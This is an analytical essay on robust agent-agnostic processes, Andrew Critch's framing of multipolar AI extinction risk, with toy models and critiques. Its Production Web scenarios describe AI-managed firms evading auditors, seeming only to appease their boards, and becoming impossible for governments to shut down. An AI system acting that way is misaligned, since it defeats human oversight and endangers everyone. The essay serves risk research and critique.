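# Robust agent-agnostic processes as a category of AI risk

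## What is a robust agent-agnostic process, and where did the idea come from?

A robust agent-agnostic process (RAAP) is a process among several agents that tends toward the same outcome no matter which agents fill its roles. An agent here is anything that makes choices: a person, a company, a government or an AI system. Andrew Critch, a mathematician who does research at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, proposed the term in March 2021. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who has written on the political economy of machine learning, gave input on the concept. Critch used the concept to explain how AI technology could lead to human extinction without any single person, company or machine causing it.

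Most technical research on extinction risk from AI has dealt with one advanced system that goes wrong. Its usual aim is intent alignment, where an AI system tries to do what the person it works for wants. Critch was thinking instead about worlds with many powerful systems and institutions. Writers on AI call such a world "multipolar", which LessWrong's *Multipolar Scenarios* defines as a world that no single AI or agent takes over.

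### A walk to a restaurant

Critch (2021), in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, explains the idea with a group of people walking to a restaurant. If one of them is distracted and wanders off, the others keep walking and she hurries to catch up. The process is robust because disturbing one member does not change where the group ends up. The order of the walkers also keeps changing, and whoever is in front takes more responsibility for the route while whoever is at the back mostly follows. The process is agent-agnostic because the roles of leader and follower remain and it matters little who holds them.

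Critch's term covers only processes that are both robust and agent-agnostic, and a process can be one without the other. A tour group with a hired guide may gather up its stragglers all day but stop once the guide goes home, so it is robust but depends on one agent. In a relay race, any runner might run any leg, but one dropped baton loses the race, so it is agent-agnostic but not robust.

Critch suggests that if someone wants to keep one person on the walk from going to the restaurant, it may be easier to talk the whole group out of going than to persuade that person alone, because a group's consensus on a plan is often fragile. He thinks extinction risk from AI may be similar. Aligning or shutting down particular AI systems or companies would not be enough to avert the process, and might even be harder than changing the structure of society as a whole.

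That last step is a conjecture, and the walk gives it only modest support. Changing a dinner plan is easy because the walkers are few, can hear one another and lose next to nothing by eating somewhere else. Competing companies and states have none of these advantages. The example does show, more narrowly, that moving one member of a group isn't always easier than moving the whole group.

Critch was unsure about the word "robust" and asked his readers whether "resilient" might be better. One commenter argued for the change because, in everyday speech, a robust thing is hard to alter, while a resilient thing recovers after being altered. On that usage, the outcome is robust because the process is resilient. The commenter cared more about being understood by ordinary listeners than about matching the engineering literature, since any remedy would involve talking to many non-experts. Although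 the distinction fits the restaurant example well, where the walkers are easy to scatter but then regroup, the original name stuck.

According to Critch, the structure of the interaction makes such a process likely. This structure consists of the roles, rules, incentives and dependencies that stay in place when particular agents come and go. He borrows the idea of a field from sociology, where it means a social arena in which researchers explain what people do by the surrounding structure rather than by freedom or chance. He treats preventing harmful RAAPs as a problem of mechanism design, the branch of economics concerned with writing rules so that participants who follow their own interests still produce a chosen result. In his summary, mechanisms cause fields, and fields cause RAAPs.

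Gilbert, commenting under the name tkgilbert, used "agent-agnostic" for cases where roles, such as producer and consumer in a market, explain the major decisions better than the particular agents do. On this view, the conduct of a given firm is not enough to explain a multipolar failure. Someone trying to understand one should ask about the market as a whole, including whether there are monopolies, where regulation fits in, whether the industry is likely to capture its regulator, and whether unions exist. He also thought that such a failure would most likely come from particular forms of market failure, which might call for new grounds for antitrust action against AI firms.

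Gilbert's version is a little weaker than Critch's. Gilbert claims that roles explain more than individuals do, which could be true by a wide or narrow margin. Critch uses stories to claim that the ending would have been the same with other agents in the same roles.

### The Production Web

In November 2020, Critch published a long post urging researchers who worry about extinction to study settings with many agents and many stakeholders. It included no concrete story of how humanity might die out in such a setting. His March 2021 post included several, and Critch told one reader of the earlier post that harmful RAAPs accounted for most of the probability he then assigned to human extinction from advanced AI.

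The main story is the Production Web. In version 1a, researchers publish an algorithm that combines language processing with planning, and competing technology companies use it to build "management assistants". The software analyses a company's cash flows, workflows and communications and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers find they can let it manage staff directly. Companies that don't do this fall behind, so nearly every industry automates its management, sometimes up to the chief executive.

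The most automated companies negotiate faster and close more deals, and they begin to trade largely with one another in materials, real estate, construction and utilities. New manufacturers with robots that can build almost anything join them. Together these firms can operate without outside input. One of them produces an "engineer-assistant" that can upgrade the management software, among other things. Within a few years, software and robots replace almost all the human workers, who leave with very generous retirement packages.

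Roughly speaking, each company now maximises production in its sector, though its actual objective is a large, opaque set of parameters left over from training the early assistants to be good at business. Goods are plentiful and very cheap. Banks are too slow for the companies, so they switch to digital currencies, which leaves government auditors without a paper trail. Board members can no longer tell whether their own companies are serving humanity or merely appeasing it. Lawyers cannot show harm either, because antitrust policy is based on consumer welfare and consumers are doing very well. By the time people are certain that something is wrong, the companies' facilities are everywhere, well defended and tied to people's basic needs. Humans then gradually run out of things they need and machines do not, such as arable land, drinking water and oxygen in the air.

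In version 1b, which Critch made by editing 1a, the algorithm yields a coding assistant, so engineering is automated before management. In version 1c, management is automated first again, but banks and governments act differently. Some banks automate themselves and keep the companies as customers. Regulators demand regular, detailed reports on what the companies spend and how it benefits society. Some countries then relax their rules to attract the companies, and their economies begin to boom. Stricter countries either follow or lose significance. Some people ask their governments to shut the companies down, but no government can find a way to do it short of civil war against the companies and everyone who depends on them.

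| | Version 1a | Version 1b | Version 1c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose work goes first | Managers | Engineers | Managers |
| Whose work follows | Engineers | Managers | Engineers |
| How the firms handle money | They leave the banks for digital currencies | As in 1a | Some banks automate and keep their business |
| Why governments fail | They have no records in human currency to audit | As in 1a | They compete to host the firms and relax their rules |
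| Ending | Humans lose control, then the means to live | The same | The same |

The order of events and the actors change from version to version, but in each one human control declines and extinction follows. The web escapes supervision no matter how or when banks and governments fall behind, as long as they eventually do. Critch attributes this shared ending to competitive pressure to produce, which he regards as a control loop, a causal circuit that keeps pushing the world back towards faster production.

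Speed is not essential either. Another version begins with a fictional currency company that releases software for automated bargaining. Developers use it to set up organisations that run themselves and trade in the currency. There are dozens of these organisations by day 60, and by day 150 they have business arrangements with almost every major company. Early in the second year, they are covering the Earth's surface with factories that build factories. Critch noted that the story strongly resembles Philip K. Dick's 1955 short story "Autofac".

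None of this is evidence that a real economy would behave the same way. The endings agree because one author wrote them to agree, and the variants state the hypothesis without testing it. One reviewer, who thought the post was among the most important ever written on AI catastrophe, objected that nearly all the scenarios make the questionable assumption that a large part of the economy can and always does make the most efficient change available. Large firms can stay inefficient for a long time, and customers can turn against a product. The objection is important because competitive pressure leads all three versions to the same ending. If companies that decline to automate can survive for decades, the versions no longer all end the same way. The reviewer expected that more work on the scenarios could address most of these factors.

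### Two explanations of one disaster

Critch offers two causal accounts of what would have happened if one of the versions came true. In the agent-focused account, many agents together destroyed humanity, each playing a significant part but none primarily responsible. In the agent-agnostic account, competitive pressure to increase production set off processes that gradually excluded humans from control of the world, and eventually from existence.

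Critch treats the agent-focused and process-focused accounts as compatible, like a chemist's and a biologist's descriptions of the human body, but they suggest different remedies. The first suggests making sure that every agent has strong preferences against the marginalisation and extinction of humans, and the second suggests reducing competitive pressure to a tolerable level and introducing demonstrably more cooperative ways of interacting. Critch calls both kinds of remedy valuable and "arguably necessary", and he concedes that nobody has yet worked out what a tolerable level would be in any given industry.

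The comparison with the sciences also reveals a weakness in the agent-agnostic account. Just as every biological process is made of chemistry, every step in the Production Web is an act by some agent. If all the boards, banks and ministries refused to take part, there would be no web. The account therefore adds something only if refusals don't accumulate, because each firm that refuses loses its business to one that doesn't. Critch and several alignment researchers disagreed at length about whether AI systems that faithfully served their owners would break that pattern.

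A RAAP can be harmful or beneficial, because the term describes only how hard a process's outcome is to change. Critch endorses Jack Clark and Gillian Hadfield's proposal for market-like competition among providers of AI regulation, which he reads as an attempt to start a RAAP that would protect society. As the technology spread, competition would keep producing regulatory solutions to match. He also thinks the safety of what social scientists call high-reliability organisations rests on many beneficial routines that people carry out and that do not depend on who is on duty.

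### Ancestors

Critch presented the RAAP as a new way to think about something that other writers had already seen in part. The closest idea in AI policy is structural risk. People who discuss AI risk often divide it into accidents, in which a system behaves in unintended ways, and misuse, in which somebody uses a system for a malicious purpose. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* (2022), which Jess Whittlestone helped to write, defines both categories and adds that they miss a great deal. In *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019), Zwetsloot and Dafoe had already argued for a third category, structure. Their examples, according to a summary published by GovAI, a centre for research on AI governance, are the potentially destabilising effects of AI on nuclear deterrence and in cyber conflict. Even if a weapon works as designed and the government that holds it wants only to deter,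 it can make a rival nervous enough to strike. Zwetsloot and Dafoe therefore ask whether a technology creates new trade-offs between private gain and public harm, or makes competition look more like winner-take-all.

The labels differ partly in where the fault lies. In the discussion under *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah noted that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing for them. To him, "structural" conveys that the problem was in the structure and that no specific person or organisation was in the wrong.

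The categories can overlap. Critch's story Flash War, for example, describes both an accident and a RAAP. In it, two countries each threaten all-out retaliation, and a malfunctioning detector sets off the war. Either better detectors or an end to the mutual threats would make the war less likely. Critch thought his idea differed from structural risk because Zwetsloot and Dafoe had paid little attention to the control loops that make such conditions persist. Others saw hardly any difference, and a footnote in *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* equates one of the ideas discussed there with the RAAP.

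Outside the policy literature, the blogger and psychiatrist Scott Alexander explored a similar idea in his essay "Meditations on Moloch" (2014). He starts from a poem by Allen Ginsberg and asks who perpetuates the current system if everyone hates it. Ginsberg's answer is Moloch, an ancient demon that nobody takes literally. In a passage reproduced in Moontower Meta's *Notes From Moloch*, Alexander explains that picturing the system as an agent makes it clearer how far it is from being one. His examples are "multipolar traps", situations in which the best course for each individual leaves the group worse off. Overfishing is a standard case. If a more scrupulous captain takes over one boat in an unregulated fishery, the other boats catch the fish he leaves. Critch's descriptions of the Production Web reminded more than one of his peers of the essay.

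Alexander came closer to the Production Web itself in 2016, when he coined the phrase "ascended economy" for a self-contained network of companies that runs without humans and gradually comes to disregard human values. Alexey Turchin and David Denkenberger later described such an economy as a product of market forces rather than of any agent. Critch wanted to add that the steps towards it do not depend much on who takes them, so he wrote the same story three times.

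The theme of being stuck came from *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017), in which Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, examines how a society can settle into bad arrangements and stay there. Critch interprets "stuck" as robust to attempts to get unstuck, so he reads the book as being about harmful RAAPs under another name. He found a related pattern in *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow's study of tightly coupled systems. Critch considers building such a system to be a RAAP itself, because engineers often fix problems caused by one tight coupling by adding another.

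Most of these authors come from the social sciences or essay writing, which worried Critch. He saw almost no overlap between the researchers thinking technically about extinction risk from AI and those thinking technically about agent-agnostic phenomena. The second group was already large and included people in multi-agent reinforcement learning, who train several AI programs in a shared environment and watch alliances, languages and tragedies of the commons emerge. When a commenter objected that safety researchers had also been thinking about such processes, Critch agreed and said he should have asked for more communication between the two communities.

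## How can an outcome survive the replacement of those who produce it?

The Production Web is an invented example of a RAAP. To find out whether a real industry is one, someone would have to run the replacement test, which means replacing one or more agents, keeping the rules and incentives fixed, and seeing whether the outcome changes.

### The test as a formula

Let Y stand for the outcome, for example "no firm in the industry still pays a person to check its software's decisions". Let s stand for the structure, and let a stand for the assignment of agents to roles, which is simply a list of who does what. Another list, a′, puts somebody else in at least one of the roles. A process is agent-agnostic to the degree that

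P(Y | s, do(a → a′)) stays close to P(Y | s, a).

P means probability and the upright bar means "given". The expression on the right is the probability of the outcome given the structure and the current agents. The expression on the left is the probability of the same outcome after someone intervenes from outside to change the agents while leaving the structure as it was. Who holds the roles hardly matters if the two probabilities are 0.95 and 0.93, but it matters a great deal if they are 0.95 and 0.20.

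The "do" comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl's work on causation. It marks the difference between finding something in a certain state and putting it there. *Causal Inference in medicine and in health policy, a summary* (2021) uses the example of a barometer. A low reading goes with rain, but pushing the needle down by hand doesn't change the weather. *External Validity* (2015) represents the world as a set of equations, in which an intervention replaces the equation that normally determines something with a fixed value and leaves the other equations alone. For an industry, this means ignoring whatever normally decides who runs the firms and specifying new people to run them.

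Without the "do", the comparison easily goes wrong. Suppose cautious managers mostly end up in industries with strict regulators, where accidents are rare. In a survey, some of the regulators' effect would then look like the managers' effect. Conversely, if firms hire cautious managers mostly just after an accident, caution can look useless.

Gilbert's weaker claim requires only that changing the structure affect the probability of the outcome more than replacing the agents does. Critch's stories work only if replacing the agents hardly changes that probability.

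### Ten firms and a human check

A hypothetical industry has ten firms that each earn 10 per period. A firm that has a person check its software's decisions pays 4 for the check and keeps 6. At the end of each period the lowest earner closes, with a draw to settle ties, and a copy of a top earner takes its place.

Suppose nine firms check and one skips. The firm that skips earns 10 and the others earn 6 each, so one of the checking firms closes and a copy of the skipping firm opens. Another checking firm is replaced this way each period, and after nine periods all ten firms skip. The schedule is the same whichever firm skipped first.

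Suppose a committed checker, a firm that always pays for the check, replaces one of the ten firms in the finished industry. It earns 6 while the other nine earn 10, and it closes at the end of the period. Replacing more firms with committed checkers has a longer-lasting effect, but the effect is permanent only if all ten are replaced.

| Change to an industry in which all ten firms skip | Skippers at once | After one period | After nine periods |
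|---|---|---|---|
| Swap in one committed checker | 9 | 10 | 10 |
| Swap in five | 5 | 6 | 10 |
| Swap in nine | 1 | 2 | 10 |
| Swap in ten | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Impose a levy of 5 on skipping, no swap | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Impose the levy and swap in one checker | 9 | 8 | 0 |

When ten firms that check arrive together, every firm earns 6. One of them still closes each period, but its replacement can only copy a firm that checks, so the checks survive.

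The levy changes s but not a. A skipper now keeps 5 and a checker 6, so firms drift toward checking, and the other nine end up copying a single committed checker. Any levy above 4 would have this effect, but with a levy of 3 the skipper still earns more, 7 to 6. If no firm checks, the levy has no effect on what firms do, because all ten earn 5 and have only one another to copy. In this industry at least, the levy works only if one unusual firm starts checking.

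### What the answer depends on

This industry is agent-agnostic for swaps of one to nine firms, given enough time, but not for a swap of all ten. A claim that some process is a RAAP therefore needs to state which replacements are allowed. If they include replacing everyone at once with people who would refuse to take part, almost no social process qualifies. It is more useful to allow only replacements that somebody could actually bring about, such as replacing a chief executive with someone who might plausibly get the job.

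The list of replacements can also be too narrow. Replacing a skipper with a similar one changes nothing, whatever the structure. This mistake is easy to make with AI agents because many of them may be near copies. Gradient Institute's *scaling sameness* warns that agents built alike can all fail on the same input, and that a person watching them may mistake the failure for agreement. Getting the same result after swapping one such agent for another would show only that the agents are alike, not that the structure produces the outcome. A fair replacement has to differ in whatever might change the outcome, which in the ten-firm industry is the willingness to pay for a check.

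The description of Y matters just as much. "All ten firms skip" comes true whoever skips first. But every firm left after nine periods is either the first skipper or a copy of it, so "the industry consists of firm 3 and its copies" is true only if firm 3 skipped first. Because the agents matter more under a finer description, critics and supporters of the idea can usually get the result they want by choosing how much detail to include. The only protection I can see is to settle on Y before the test, at a level of detail that somebody has reason to care about.

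The effect of a replacement also depends on how long we wait to measure it. A committed checker looks effective if we count firms on the day it arrives, but useless if we count them a period later. Even the complete swap can come undone over time. If each of the ten checkers had a one in a hundred chance per period of lapsing into skipping, the first lapse would come after about ten periods on average, and within nine more every firm would skip.

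Agents who stay in place may also respond to the swap. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) combines Pearl's method with game theory and distinguishes interventions by whether the players can adapt to them. If the change comes after everyone has settled on a strategy, the players carry on as planned, but if they know about it beforehand, they may choose differently. Unannounced and announced swaps therefore test different things, although the difference presumably shrinks as people find out. *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (2024) extends the method to cases in which only some of the players know, which is probably the usual situation when a company quietly replaces a manager with software.

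Hammond and colleagues also analyze a hiring game. A worker, hard-working or lazy with equal probability, decides whether to go to university, and an automated hiring system can see whether the worker has a degree but not whether they are hard-working. The game has three kinds of equilibrium, outcomes in which neither side could gain by changing its strategy alone. If nobody studies and everybody gets a job, the worker's payoff averages 5. If everybody studies, the effort lowers the average to 3.5, and in a mixed pattern it is 4. Because the same rules allow all three, when Hammond and colleagues ask what would follow from a change, they report a set of values, one for each equilibrium that fits.

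The ten-firm industry is similar because it can remain stable with every firm checking or with every firm skipping. Its rules determine how many firms must switch to move it from one state to the other, but not which state it is in. Without the levy, one firm is enough to move it in one direction, while the other direction takes all ten.

The most contestable part of the formula is holding s fixed, because agents write rules as well as follow them. If the committed checker spent its only period persuading a legislature to impose the levy, and one like-minded firm opened later, the industry would change for good. A test with fixed rules would miss this. It makes sense to run the test both with s fixed, to learn how much agents matter within the rules, and with s free to respond, to learn how much they matter overall. Critch's suggestion that particular companies and AI systems may be poor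 targets requires that agents still matter little when the rules can respond.

### Is there always a control loop?

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, Critch argues that a RAAP is robust because it probably has a control loop that keeps it going. A thermostat, for example, measures the temperature and switches the boiler on or off to bring the room back to its setting, no matter who opened the window. In the Production Web, competition has the same role. Critch hopes that people who have identified the loop can predict the general outcome, or interfere with it, without knowing which agents will bring it about.

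An outcome can survive replacement without a feedback loop that detects and corrects departures from it. Suppose each of ten firms tosses a fair coin once to decide whether to skip its checks, and let Y be "at least one firm skips". The probability of Y is 1,023 in 1,024. If a firm that always checks replaces one of them, the probability is still 511 in 512. Y is likely because so many combinations of tosses produce it.

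We can tell the cases apart with a different experiment, in which we turn most of the skippers back into checkers and then leave the industry alone. The coin-tossing firms stay as the change left them, while in the industry with closures and copies the skipping returns. So the replacement test can establish that the outcome doesn't depend on who produces it, but finding a loop requires disturbing the system and waiting to see whether the outcome returns. A loop is worth finding because someone can break it either by cutting off the signal that triggers the correction or by blocking the correction itself.

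Critch discusses competition at length and doesn't draw up a list of loops. His stories contain at least five.

### Five ways to hold a course

The simplest loop refills vacant roles. Undone work is the signal, and somebody else taking it up is the correction, as when the person leading a group walk drops back and the next person starts choosing the streets. *Accidents, Normal*, an encyclopedia entry on Charles Perrow's theory of accidents, gives the example of a university, which can find a substitute for an absent teacher or dean. AI agents can be replaced in much the same way if the records are good. *Where Reliability Lives* (2026) describes killing AI agents in the middle of a task and restarting them as fresh sessions, which got their history from the surrounding institution.

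A post stops being refilled when the organisation abolishes it or nobody else can do the job. Refilling also stops when all the substitutes fail together, a danger people tend to underrate. *An Outlook on the Opportunities and Challenges of Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2025) points out that the usual mathematical argument that extra agents make a system more reliable assumes their errors are independent. In a majority vote among eleven agents that are each wrong a tenth of the time, the majority is wrong about three times in ten thousand if they err independently. If the eleven are copies that always err together, it is wrong one time in ten, as often as a single agent.

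In competitive displacement, the signal is relative earnings, and the correction is that low earners lose customers, investors or the business itself. The ten-firm industry runs on this loop alone, and its result depends on the harsh assumption that some firm closes every period, even though a checker that keeps 6 is still making money. If a firm closed only when it earned less than 5, nine checkers and one skipper would go on as they are indefinitely, and the number of checks would depend on who happened to run the firms.

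This is a small version of the objection that large companies can stay inefficient for decades. It suggests that the loop is to be expected in markets where customers or investors leave over slight differences in price or return. A levy could break the loop, and so could customers willing to pay more for a checked product. If they paid 5 extra, the checkers would earn 11 and the skippers 10.

Imitation can produce the same drift without any closures. If the lowest earner sees the top earner's success, copies its practice and stays in business, all ten firms still skip after nine periods. In the fast version of the Production Web, some automated organisations run anonymous news sites whose leaks make companies more willing to deal with those organisations. Others notice and set up their own sites between day 120 and day 180. Protecting weak firms from bankruptcy would break the displacement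 loop but would not stop imitation.

Secrecy about methods or results would slow imitation. Delayed losses are a worse problem. Suppose skipping the check causes a loss of 50 in one period out of ten. That averages 5 per period, more than the check costs. But in the other nine periods, a firm that skips the check reports the best results, and firms that look only at the latest accounts will copy that firm.

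When agents punish deviators, the signal is a visible breach of the prevailing practice, and the correction is a penalty that others impose on the offender. Critch's example is Flash War, which has two versions. In one, each country's detection system retaliates automatically. In the other, human delegates watch the system under public instructions to retaliate if they see an attack. A false alarm kills everyone in both versions. Critch sees the same background process in both, the deterrence of major threats with major threats.

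The two stories are a rather weak test of replacement, though. Using human delegates doesn't change the outcome as long as they obey, but a delegate who doubted the alarm and waited might change it. The story also shows a danger in loops of every kind, because a correction follows the signal whether the signal is true or false.

Punishing usually hurts the punisher too, and this can gradually break the loop. Suppose that, in the earlier example of nine checkers and one skipper with no levy, each checker spends 1 to take 1 away from the skipper. The skipper then earns 1 and the checkers earn 5, so the skipper closes. If one checker leaves the punishing to the others, it earns 6, more than anyone else, so the newcomer that replaces the skipper copies it. If this happens often enough that only four punishers remain, the next skipper earns 6 while the punishers earn 5, and one of the punishers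 closes instead. Secrecy also breaks the loop, because others can't punish a breach they don't notice.

The remaining loop is dependence that makes it hard to leave. The signal is the shortage or loss of income that people face when they leave, and the correction is that they come back or that others who need the system stop them from leaving. The governments in the Production Web can't close the companies without fighting the people who depend on them. In the fast version, homeowners receive free cars, yachts and sometimes new houses to deter them from opposing the automated organisations through regulation. A second supplier, a stockpile or a joint departure would make leaving easier. A more determined official in a single ministry would achieve little unless she could persuade the others to join her.

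I'm less sure that dependence counts as a control loop. It keeps agents doing what they already do but doesn't steer them toward a particular outcome, so in the ten-firm industry it would preserve universal checking as readily as universal skipping. It may matter mainly by locking in whatever displacement or imitation has already produced.

This arithmetic shows only that such mechanisms could do what Critch says. Their strength in a given industry has to be measured, and his post offers stories instead of measurements. A measurement would have to cover several feedback loops at once, because an industry where firms copy the leaders and laggards go out of business will keep drifting if only one of those processes is stopped.

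### Does tight coupling breed more of itself?

Critch suggests that one tight coupling creates a need for another. If so, building tightly coupled systems would itself be a RAAP, with engineers in the replaceable roles.

In a tightly coupled system, as Perrow uses the term, work can't wait, the steps come in a fixed order, and only one method reaches the goal, according to *Accidents, Normal*. There is little slack in supplies, equipment or staff, and substitutes exist only where the designers provided for them. In a loosely coupled system, people can delay, rearrange and improvise. In *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) stress how quickly effects can spread in a tightly coupled system, where each part is closely linked to many others and a change in one can alter the rest.

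Perrow distinguished coupling from complexity, by which he meant the potential for unplanned or unexpected interactions. A dam is tightly coupled, but an engineer can understand how it fails, while a university is full of unexpected interactions but has plenty of slack. Perrow's "normal" accidents happen in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. He developed the theory after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, where four failures interacted. Operators could easily have handled any one of them alone, and three of the four had happened before.

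This makes tight coupling seem at odds with agent-agnosticism. In the daily running of a tightly coupled plant, few people or parts can stand in for others, so a swap might well change the outcome. But Critch's claim is about how such plants come to exist. If the engineer who adds a patch is replaced, the next engineer, facing the same fault and the same deadline, will probably add one too. The fault is the signal, and the correction is a new connection that leaves the system slightly more tangled.

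Precautions sometimes backfire in this way. Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* that warnings and safeguards add complexity and may create new kinds of accident. The book's publisher cites Chernobyl, where tests of a new safety system helped to produce the meltdown. Dulac and colleagues describe a near meltdown in 1966 at the Fermi reactor in Michigan, where a piece of zirconium installed as an extra safety feature broke off and stopped the flow of coolant to the core. These cases support the claim that a safeguard can cause an accident, but they are much weaker evidence that one coupling leads to the next.

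Dulac and colleagues think Perrow was too pessimistic because the only engineering remedy he considered was redundancy, such as spare parts and backup systems. Designers can also replace a dangerous material with a harmless one or remove unnecessary complexity. These changes often make a system both simpler and safer. Their main example of a deliberately loosened system is air traffic control. Its designers divided the airspace into sectors, limited the contact between them and kept aircraft far enough apart for controllers to correct a mistake in time.

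*Accidents, Normal* reports that many systems began as both complex and tightly coupled, but almost all of them have since become simpler or more loosely coupled. This is harder for Critch to explain. If coupling generally led to more coupling, the oldest systems should be the most tightly coupled, and they aren't.

The same entry does suggest where Critch's rule might hold. Tight coupling saves money, and competition pushes operators to run plants hotter and faster, while the public bears some of the losses from accidents. Under those conditions, successive engineers have a reason to tighten the system, whereas designers who bear the losses from failures have a reason to loosen it. On this reading, the loop comes from how gains and losses are distributed, and the habit of patching is only the means by which it operates.

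## How does such a process differ from runaway feedback?

Feedback occurs when the effects of a change act back on whatever changed. Engineers call it negative when it opposes the change and positive when it adds to it, and neither word means good or bad. In a toilet cistern, which uses negative feedback, a flush lowers the float, which opens a valve, and the incoming water lifts the float until the valve shuts. A microphone too close to its own loudspeaker produces positive feedback. It picks up a faint hum, the amplifier makes the hum louder, and the microphone picks up the louder hum. The hum soon becomes a squeal, which grows until the amplifier reaches its limit.

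Suppose a disturbance starts at size 8. If a feedback loop halves it at each step, its size runs 8, 4, 2, 1, and after ten steps it is below 0.01. If the loop instead increases it by half at each step, its size runs 8, 12, 18, 27, and after ten steps it is above 460.

The control loops Critch describes use negative feedback. Runaway feedback enlarges a disturbance, while a RAAP corrects disturbances and stays on its course. That course can still end badly, just as a ship's autopilot that corrects for every gust will hold a heading that leads onto rocks.

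But the same rules can amplify one disturbance and correct another. In the ten-firm industry, skipping spreads if one firm starts to skip while the rest check, but checking dies out if one firm starts to check while the rest skip. A process is therefore runaway or self-correcting only relative to a particular starting state.

The fast version of the Production Web also includes simple runaway growth. Near the end, each automated factory builds five more factories a day until it uses up its materials. Without that limit, one factory would become about 280,000 in a week. Three organisations expand like this, and when one pulls ahead they divide the Earth among themselves to avoid a conflict. Critch claims that competition would produce such factories whichever organisation built them. How fast something grows is a separate question from how much it matters who takes part, and both can be calculated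 exactly in an old model of riots.

### One person in a hundred

*Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) assigns each member of a crowd a threshold, the number of people who must already be rioting before that person joins. The threshold reflects the costs and benefits of joining. The risk of arrest falls as a riot grows, so a cautious person waits for a large one, while an instigator has a threshold of 0 and will start rioting alone. The model also applies to strikes, the adoption of new products, and leaving a boring lecture when nobody wants to go first.

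Let r(t) be the share of the crowd rioting at time t, and let F(x) be the share whose threshold is x or lower. Then

r(t + 1) = F[r(t)],

because the people rioting at the next step are exactly those whose thresholds the present riot satisfies. The riot stops growing when F(r) = r.

In Granovetter's example, 100 people stand in a square, one with each threshold from 0 to 99. A person's threshold is the number of others who must be rioting before that person joins. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, which brings in the person with threshold 1. Those two bring in the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 have joined. If the person with threshold 1 is replaced by someone with threshold 2, the riot ends with one person because nobody is willing to be the second rioter. Granovetter remarks that newspapers would describe a mob of radicals in the first square and a lone troublemaker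 among solid citizens in the second, although the two crowds are almost identical.

This cascade is runaway feedback, and it fails the replacement test badly. Replacing people other than the one with threshold 1 can also cut the riot short. If someone who would never riot takes the place of the person with threshold 40, the riot stops at 40 people. Averaged over all 100 such replacements, the final number of rioters is 49.5.

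*Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II* (Macy and Evtushenko, 2020) gives the general condition for a riot to reach everybody. In a crowd of 100, more than L people must have a threshold of L or lower, for every number L from 0 to 99. In the evenly spread crowd, the number of such people is only one more than L at each level, so removing anybody can open a gap. Suppose instead that the 100 people have thresholds from 0 to 49, with two people at each. The riot then grows from 2 to 6, 14, 30, 62 and 100. The number of such people is now at least two more than L at every level except the last, so the riot still reaches everyone else if any one person is removed.

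| Who gives way to a person who never joins | Rioters, one person at each threshold from 0 to 99 | Rioters, two people at each threshold from 0 to 49 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 100 | 100 |
| One person with threshold 0 | 0 | 99 |
| One person with threshold 1 | 1 | 99 |
| One person with threshold 40 | 40 | 99 |
| Everyone with threshold 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the second crowd, no single replacement stops the riot. Replacing two people stops it only if they are the two instigators, who are one of 4,950 possible pairs. The riot is still runaway feedback, and it spreads faster than in the first crowd, but it is also agent-agnostic when only one person is replaced.

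The second crowd's lower average threshold, 24.5 against the first crowd's 49.5, isn't enough to explain this. Granovetter also considers crowds with an average threshold of 25 whose thresholds follow a bell curve. When the standard deviation, a measure of spread, is a little under 12.2, about six people riot. When it is a little over 12.2, nearly everyone does. Near that point, a few people arriving or leaving can decide the outcome, even though the average is almost the same as the second crowd's.

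Real people don't follow their thresholds exactly, which may make cascades less sensitive to who is present. Macy and Evtushenko simulated crowds of 100 drawn at random from Granovetter's borderline population. When people always obeyed their thresholds, nearly everyone rioted in about a quarter of the crowds, and the riot stalled in the rest. When people acted against their thresholds by mistake, about 3 per cent of the time on average, every crowd ended in a full riot within about 25 steps. Usually somebody joined early and filled a gap in the thresholds. The outcome remained hard to predict in groups of ten, because there were fewer people to make such a mistake.

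Mistakes didn't always make cascades larger on average. In crowds with evenly spread thresholds and one random gap, they made the final size more predictable but left its average at roughly half the crowd. The simulations don't show how often real people make mistakes, but they make it less likely that the extreme fragility of Granovetter's first example is typical of large populations.

### A false alarm and a standing threat

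In Critch's Flash War scenario, a runaway event happens within a stable arrangement. Two countries deter each other with threats of all-out retaliation until a false alarm sets off a war. The war starts whether machines retaliate on their own (version 1a) or human delegates do it (version 1b).

Under mutual deterrence, the threat of retaliation normally works as negative feedback, because it discourages governments from attacking. After a false alarm, the same threat amplifies one faulty reading into an all-out war.

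Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* says that "harmful accident" and "harmful RAAP" are not mutually exclusive labels. To test this with invented figures, suppose a false alarm has a 1 in 100 chance of occurring each year and always starts a war. The chance of war within a century is then 63 per cent. Detectors that gave a tenth as many false alarms would lower it to about 10 per cent. With the old detectors, delegates who disbelieved half the alarms would lower it to 39 per cent. If both countries withdrew their threats, false alarms would no longer start wars.

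Over a century, better detectors or more sceptical delegates make a large difference to the chance of war, and "accident" is a useful description. Over a thousand years, war becomes 63 per cent likely even with the better detectors and more than 99 per cent likely with the sceptical delegates, so these improvements mostly affect when it happens. Critch is right that both labels can apply to one war, but whether the second applies depends on how long the threats stay in place.

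A RAAP can cause harm without an accident. Critch also describes a slow war in which nothing malfunctions, but each side reluctantly keeps building lethal robots and casualties mount until nobody is left. He thinks a flash war might be more likely to cause extinction, because a slow one leaves more time for somebody to make peace.

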